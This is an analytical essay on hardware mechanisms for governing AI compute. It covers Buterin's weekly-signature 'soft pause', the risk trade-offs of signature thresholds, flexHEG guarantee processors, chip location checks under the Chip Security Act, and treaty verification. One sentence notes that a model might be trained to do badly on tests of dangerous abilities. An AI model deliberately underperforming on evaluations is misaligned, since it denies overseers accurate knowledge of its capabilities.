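Buterin calls this control a global "soft pause" button. He would turn to it only if liability proved too weak. It is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He thinks a year of preparing with wartime urgency could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. The button would also add a chokepoint to nearly every AI data centre on Earth, so it is a good test of whether an opponent of chokepoints can design one he would trust.

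### How the soft pause would work

Manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into all new industrial AI hardware. Each week the chip would check for digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The hardware would run for another week only if all three had signed. In normal times the bodies would sign every week and developers would barely notice. If a near-superintelligent AI began to do things that threatened a catastrophe, any one of the bodies could pause the hardware by not signing.

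*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason for requiring permission to run instead of sending an order to stop. A chip's owner controls the messages that reach it and could block an order to stop, but cannot supply a signature that nobody has made.

Buterin's other design choices address d/acc supporters' objections to gatekeepers. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not sign for one company and refuse another, as the Commerce Department in effect did when it singled out Anthropic in June 2026. The chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would prevent anyone from secretly giving a favoured user a valid signature.

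Identical signatures also make exemptions harder. A government can easily amend a shutdown law to spare the army's data centres, but it has no practical way to keep one device running without keeping them all running. Inspectors could check at random that the hardware contains the mechanism. A company that wanted to keep training through a crisis would have to capture all three bodies.

Buterin leaves out consumer hardware because he does not want spy chips or kill switches in laptops. He would settle for a cut of 90% because he does not want to force harsh measures on small countries to reach the last few chips. He expects the nuisance of going online every week for a signature to create pressure against extending the scheme to consumers. That may be optimistic, since people already put up with phones and games that need regular online checks. American export controls also grew steadily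 because companies used the gaps in each version, and a pause that left out consumer chips would give developers a reason to use more of them.

The soft pause is therefore much less selective than an export licence, but it is just as discretionary. No published rule determines when the chips stop, so three committees decide every week on whatever evidence they have. Buterin wants a pause to last a year or two, but the signature rule has no end date, and a body that liked its new importance could keep refusing to sign.

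Because the pause treats all chips alike, it would stop a hospital's scan-reading software along with a reckless developer's training run. It also could not switch off a single stolen cluster, because the signature that keeps every other chip running would keep the stolen ones running too.

### Three signatures or two?

The number of signatures required determines which mistake is more likely. Suppose each body has a 1% chance in any year of wrongly refusing to sign, and that the three make their mistakes independently. If the chips need all three signatures, one refusal stops them, and the yearly chance of a wrongful halt is

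1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

If two signatures are enough, it takes two refusals to stop the chips:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

In a real crisis, the opposite danger is that bodies sign when they should refuse. Suppose each of the three bodies independently has a 20% chance of doing so. If one refusal is enough for a pause, the pause fails only when all three sign, which has a chance of 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two refusals are needed, it fails when at least two bodies sign, which has a chance of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

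| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of a wrongful halt in a year | Chance that the pause fails in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 10.4% |
| Any one | 0.0001% | 48.8% |

Over ten years, the three-signature rule would have about a 26% chance of causing at least one wrongful halt. The two-signature rule would have a 0.3% chance, and even that is an overestimate, because the two refusals would have to fall in the same week to stop anything.

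The better rule depends on how likely a crisis is and how bad a failed pause would be. If a crisis has a 1% chance of arriving in a given year, requiring all three signatures is better only if a failed pause would be more than about 31 times as harmful as a wrongful halt. Someone who thinks a failed pause could end in human extinction will easily accept that it would be, while someone who expects a serious accident that people could recover from may prefer two signatures.

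The result depends more on the inputs than on the formula. A 1% yearly chance of a wrongful refusal means one per century on average, or one in about 5,200 weekly signings, and few international organisations have a record that good. A strike, a lost key or a budget dispute would count as a refusal, since a missing signature has the same effect on the chips whatever the cause.

Assuming that the bodies decide independently is even more generous. They might depend on the same governments for money, or judge the danger from the same developer's report. Suppose that in a crisis, some shared pressure has a 10% chance of making all three sign, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The pause then fails with a chance of 10.7% under the three-signature rule and 19.4% under the two-signature rule. Requiring the third signature still lowers the risk by almost nine percentage points,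 but adding more signatures could never bring it below 10%, because the shared pressure would affect every body.

The calculations also assume that refusals are honest mistakes. Under Buterin's rule, any one body can stop the world's industrial AI chips, so each is a single point of failure and a very strong chokepoint. A government that controlled one of them could threaten to withhold next week's signature until others met its demands. The threat would be especially credible from a country with plenty of computing power outside the scheme, because a halt would hurt its rivals more.

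*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 companion to the paper by Petrie and colleagues, offers a partial remedy. Under its proposal, a few major states or groups of states approve the rules built into AI chips. All of them must sign any new rule, and existing rules expire after a set time, perhaps three months. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so a single approver cannot coerce the others by refusing to sign. The second row of the table shows this arrangement with three approvers. Two of them could still threaten the third, and a refusal might take up to three months to have any effect, compared with a week in Buterin's scheme.

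The study also considers keeping the veto on purpose. If AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should go ahead only with the consent of every major power. That argument would appeal to a country that was falling behind, because it could use the veto to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology.

Another remedy would reduce the harm from a wrongful halt. A chip whose permission had run out could fall back on a fixed set of allowed uses, which the study compares to a bill of rights. Small clusters could still run any computation, and larger ones could run particular models that the approvers had permanently declared safe, so a hospital could keep using its model for reading scans. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in those rules later. According to the study, early versions of the technology probably could not include them.

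### Chips that can prove what they have done

The soft pause does only one thing. Petrie and colleagues wanted something governments could adapt to dangers they cannot yet describe, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The British research-funding agency ARIA commissioned their work.

A flexHEG is a tamper-proof case that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the case passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it and sign statements about what the chip has computed. If someone breaks into the case, the device erases its secret keys, and designers could also make it permanently disable the chip. The circuit that does this is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it.

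The guarantee processors would attach a signed receipt to each piece of work. If three chips contributed 4, 5 and 6 units of computing to a model, their receipts would add up to 15, and the final statement could include only the fact that the model used fewer than 20 units. A regulator could check that a training run stayed under a limit without learning the run's exact size, its data or the model's design.

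Receipts can also show that something did not happen. In a month, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If receipts for harmless work account for 2.5 × 10²⁵ of them, only about 10²⁴ remain unexplained, far too few for a training run of 10²⁶. The guarantee processors would record idle time too, so an idle data centre would not look suspicious.

How much power this gives to outsiders depends on how people configure it:

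- Verification only. The owner can prove a claim or decline to, and the device blocks nothing.
- Binding commitments. Owners lock their own chips into a rule for a fixed period, usually because a rival has done the same, and cannot undo it early.
- A shared ruleset. Every chip enforces the same limits, which only the approvers can change.
- Operating licences. The chip needs permission from an authority, which can refuse it to one owner and grant it to another.

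Buterin's pause is an operating licence that cannot be granted selectively. Binding commitments are probably closest to what d/acc supporters want, because no outside body holds a key. For example, two developers could each agree to train nothing above 10²⁷ operations for six months, and renew the agreement well before it expired so that neither was caught unprepared if the other withdrew. However, a developer that made no commitment could still train anything.

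David Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, had hoped for chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves, without reporting to anybody. No authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. He and his co-authors concluded that this is probably out of reach for now, because nobody should trust a new security device that completely. Inspectors would have to visit occasionally, and they would need a register of owners and locations.

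There are also some judgements that no chip can make. A guarantee processor cannot determine whether someone looking for flaws in a program means to repair them or exploit them. The same problem led OpenAI to check the identities of its cyber customers. The processor also cannot easily determine whether a model is safe, since a developer might train the model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues consider some version of their proposal feasible, but expect the physical security and the software to take several years.

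### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Checking a chip's location requires much less of the hardware. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The result usually identifies a country or region, not a building. The chip can also delay its reply so that the timing shows only that it is inside the permitted area.

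Location checks have made more political progress than any other idea in this field. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to reduce smuggling to China, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with two other chip measures, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. Congress had not yet voted on the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

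Supporters say the act requires location verification, as in the committee statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The March text was looser, in that the Commerce Department would choose a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, a feature of the chip or periodic audits of the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea notes that the bill did not require companies to install tracking or a remote off switch, and that the department could waive some of its rules to protect American competitiveness.

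The deadlines are generous too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds that the March text extends the original deadline for the basic mechanism from 180 days to one year. The department would get two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might arrive four years after the act. Rehman is a blogger without legal training who wants faster action against AI risk, but the dates come from the bill. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the final negotiations.

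In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had an interest in saying so and had nothing in writing to support it. Nvidia then provided stronger evidence by announcing that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American audits.

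A location check cannot stop a chip from running, so it offers less scope for abuse than a soft pause. But it gives the manufacturer and the Commerce Department a regular view of chips after the sale, which they previously lacked, and so extends what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect to hardware in other countries. The controls are also one-sided, covering exported chips but not those in American data centres. They would show that a cluster is in Malaysia, but not what anyone is training on it.

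Rehman points out that the act would let the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and wants to make this compulsory because the records could later help verify a treaty. Buterin also mentions registration and location checks as ways to prepare for a pause. But a register of only exported chips would be a poor start for a treaty, because China would first ask about the chips in the United States.

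### Verifying an agreement between rivals

Governments that do not trust each other would normally ask a neutral third party to inspect both sides. Petrie and colleagues propose flexHEGs because they doubt that such a party exists. They would still combine the devices with visits to data centres, rewards for whistleblowers and spying. If the main states trusted each other enough, these simpler methods might make the devices unnecessary.

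The companion study asks whether an agreement between two rivals would last. Let V be how much a country values winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and w the chance that the country that breaks the agreement first wins the race. If losing is worth nothing, neither side gains by cheating as long as

V × (1 − d) × w < 1

If V is 1.5 and d is 10%, the agreement holds while w is below 74%. If V is 2, w must stay below 56%, only slightly better than even odds. The result depends heavily on how much leaders want to win, as it did in Katzke and Futerman's model of the same race. Fast detection helps because it keeps w close to one half.

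The study therefore favors verification alone, which may produce a more stable agreement than chips that enforce the rules automatically. If one side catches the other cheating, it can drop the limits immediately, whereas limits built into its chips would still bind it while the cheater raced ahead. The drawback is that a broken verification agreement could lead to a sudden rush, since both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted computing power ready to use.

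An open design does not prove that a particular chip follows it. The factories would need outside monitors, and inspectors would have to take some finished chips apart and compare them with the design. They would need to examine about 300 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one in a hundred, and more if the fault were rarer.

None of these designs removes the need for trust altogether:

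| Design | The chip maker must | Who holds the key | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pause | Fit the signature check to all industrial chips, without exceptions | Three international bodies, each able to stop every chip | Whoever carries out the random checks |
| FlexHEG, verification only | Build the published design faithfully | Nobody outside can stop a chip | Monitors at factories and occasional visitors to data centres |
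| FlexHEG with shared rules | Do the same | The approving states, together | The same people |
| Chip Security Act | Track its chips or support audits, and report honestly | Nobody, unless Commerce adds a lock | The Commerce Department, or the companies themselves |
| Treaty without special chips | Report every advanced chip it makes | Nobody | Foreign inspectors and each side's spies |

Designs with no outside key holder are the hardest to misuse, but they cannot stop anyone who refuses to cooperate. A safety advocate who mainly fears a reckless developer will therefore want somebody to hold a key. If somebody does, a d/acc supporter will want to know how many people must agree before it can be used.

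Every design depends on the chip maker. Because most advanced chips come from a few companies, a fault in one widely used security processor could disable much of the world's AI hardware. Chip makers could limit that risk by using several independently written versions of the signature check, as Ethereum does with its software, though inspectors would then have to understand each version.

### Chips already sold and chips for armies

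A pause button built into new hardware doesn't affect chips already in use. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip carried the mechanism, older chips would make up 10% of the total after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6 years. Only then could the button deliver the cuts Buterin wants. If computing power tripled every year, reaching those shares would take 2.1 and 4.2 years. Buterin guesses that abilities move from a supercomputer to a laptop in about five years, so a delay in installing the mechanism uses up much of the time in which it would be useful.

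Upgrading existing chips could shorten the wait. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider adding hardware to existing chips and changing their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. Petrie and colleagues also suggest seals and cameras, which can reveal tampering with a chip but cannot stop it from running.

The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If Huawei alone stayed out, nearly 4% of the new computing power expected in 2026 would be outside the scheme. A 90% cut would still be possible, but much of the remaining computing power would be in China. The United States would be unlikely to accept such a pause, and China would reject one that left American chips running.

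Better methods would also weaken the pause over time. If the computing needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, it would offset a 90% cut in computing power after about 2.1 years, or 1.3 years if it fell sixfold a year. Progress on methods would probably slow, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but a pause much longer than Buterin proposes would still gradually lose its effect.

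Armed forces are the hardest group to bind. Buterin's shared signature works well if they buy the same chips as everyone else. But a government that feared a foreign veto over its defence systems would probably order separate chips without the mechanism before it signed anything. Inspectors could look for such orders at the few factories that make advanced chips. According to the companion study, no country has a complete supply chain of its own, which gives other states some leverage if they are willing to let inspectors into those factories and act on what they find.

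The chips themselves would be little help, because a processor can hardly detect whether it is steering a delivery drone or an armed one. Petrie and colleagues suggest a more modest guarantee that civilian models would run only in known civilian data centres. This would keep an army from secretly using a civilian company's best model, but not from training its own.

### Who would agree to it?

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centres, and Buterin replied that he would rather have a pause button. He reasoned that a moratorium hurts developers from the first day, whereas a pause button would barely affect them until someone used it. A moratorium would also leave existing data centres running in an emergency. It could delay the button too, since older chips would remain a large share of the total if nobody built new data centres. But a government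 can impose a moratorium with ordinary planning law, without waiting years for new hardware.

Neither idea is close to becoming American policy. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure, which his administration says will allow more data centres (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The bill had support from both parties.

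Stricter control of chips going to China is popular with both parties too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scandal over Jensen Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset added to the pressure. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their midterm vote. That concern could eventually support limits at home, but a vote to track China's chips is not evidence that Congress would let foreign bodies switch off American chips.

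"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, asked for tools that would make it possible to slow AI development. People who disagree about whether to pause can agree to ask for these tools, because building them commits nobody to using them. But the choice of who holds the keys is built into the hardware, so governments would have to make it before production starts.

Petrie and colleagues expect a comprehensive agreement only if major governments come to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear weapons, perhaps after a serious incident. They argue that these governments would impose some oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs would at least make it more private and easier for several countries to share. But if governments wait for such an incident before ordering the hardware, most chips in use at the time will not have it.
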